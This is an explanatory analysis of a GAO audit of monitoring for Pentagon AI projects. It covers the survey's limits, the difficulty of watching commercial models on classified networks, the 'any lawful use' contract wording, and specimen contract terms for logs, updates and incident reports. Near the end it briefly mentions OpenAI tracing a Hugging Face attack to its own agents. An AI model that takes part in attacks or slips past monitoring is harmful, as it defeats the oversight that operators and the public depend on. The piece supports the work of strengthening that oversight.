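Three of the ten Pentagon AI projects that GAO surveyed had no monitoring, but this share can't be applied to all of the department's AI projects. The ten were not a random sample, and GAO warns against generalising from them. They also made up fewer than 3 percent of the department's AI uses, since it had counted 378 by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Even if the sample had been random, the result would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects having no monitoring, at 95 percent confidence.

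Answering "don't know" is also different from answering "no". Czyz pointed out that some projects were at an early stage, and a team that has barely started may not have planned that far. The answer is still concerning from someone chosen to speak for the project, because monitoring is easiest to build in at the start.

The seven who said yes also deserve some doubt, because they were describing plans for after deployment that may not be carried out. A yes could mean anything from live error rates on a commander's screen to a monthly spreadsheet that nobody reads. Cyber Command's answers covered only one project, so they don't show how it monitors its other tools.

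Respondents answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, months before the January strategy, although GAO updated its summaries of the projects with information up to March 2026. The answers therefore show that the problem is older than the strategy, but they can't show that the strategy weakened monitoring.

The staffing and task counts are better evidence because they come from the department's own officials and records and do not depend on a sample. However, the 29 unfinished lines of effort may include few that concern monitoring, and publishing a document could be enough to complete one. The audit supports the modest conclusion that, in mid-2025, at least three offices could not confirm that anyone would monitor an AI project in service, and the division meant to help them had few staff.

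### Who can monitor a commercial model on a classified network

An AI company normally monitors its models in use through its own servers, where it can spot errors, misuse and attacks. On a classified network, the company may see little or nothing, because uncleared staff cannot read the prompts and outputs, and an isolated network sends no data back. The military force using the model has the data but may lack details of the model's internals and people who can interpret its behaviour.

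The audit contains an example of each difficulty. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were unavailable in its classified environment, and that the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. In the port operation, the Marine Corps' problem would prevent the monitor from running alongside the tool. If the Air Force's problem arose instead, the monitor could run, but engineers might not be able to explain why an alert went off.

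Isolation helps monitoring in one way, because the supplier cannot reach the network to replace a model unannounced. Somebody has to carry each new version across, and the force can test it at that point and record which version is in service. The 30-day target limits the time available for this step.

The strategy also requires the department to include "any lawful use" wording in its contracts for AI services, and to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The department gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until early July 2026, to add the wording. It argues that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The legal commentary objects that the wording moves risk management from the supplier to the government. If so, the government needs to do more monitoring itself to make up for the checks it has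 asked suppliers to drop.

In the same strategy, the department also told programme managers to enforce modular designs with documented interfaces, so that a third party can connect its own software without the main contractor's support. An independent company, or the force's own engineers, could then attach a monitor to the port tool and read the results without asking the supplier.

Public policy is thinner on what contracts must say. Under the testing manual, testers work with the programme manager to inform contracts on access to the supplier's models, training data and assurance documents. The manual says the list isn't exhaustive. But the access it names serves mainly to test the model, and the items do not include logs from operations, notice of updates or reports of incidents. Most of the contracts themselves are not public, and some may cover all three. For the port tool, a force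 could ask for terms such as these:

| Subject | Specimen term |
|---|---|
| Logs | The force keeps the full record of inputs, outputs and settings, in a format its own engineers can read |
| Updates | Every change to the model or its settings has a new version number and advance notice; the previous version stays available for 90 days |
| Incidents | The supplier reports within 24 hours any serious fault or breach involving the same model, whichever customer it affected |
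| Testing | The force may test the exact version in service on data that the supplier never sees |

The term on incidents would be the hardest to negotiate, because other customers may have secrets of their own. No wording could guarantee a prompt warning either, since a 24-hour deadline starts only when the supplier knows there is something to report, and OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Until the supplier knows, the force would have to rely on its own logs.
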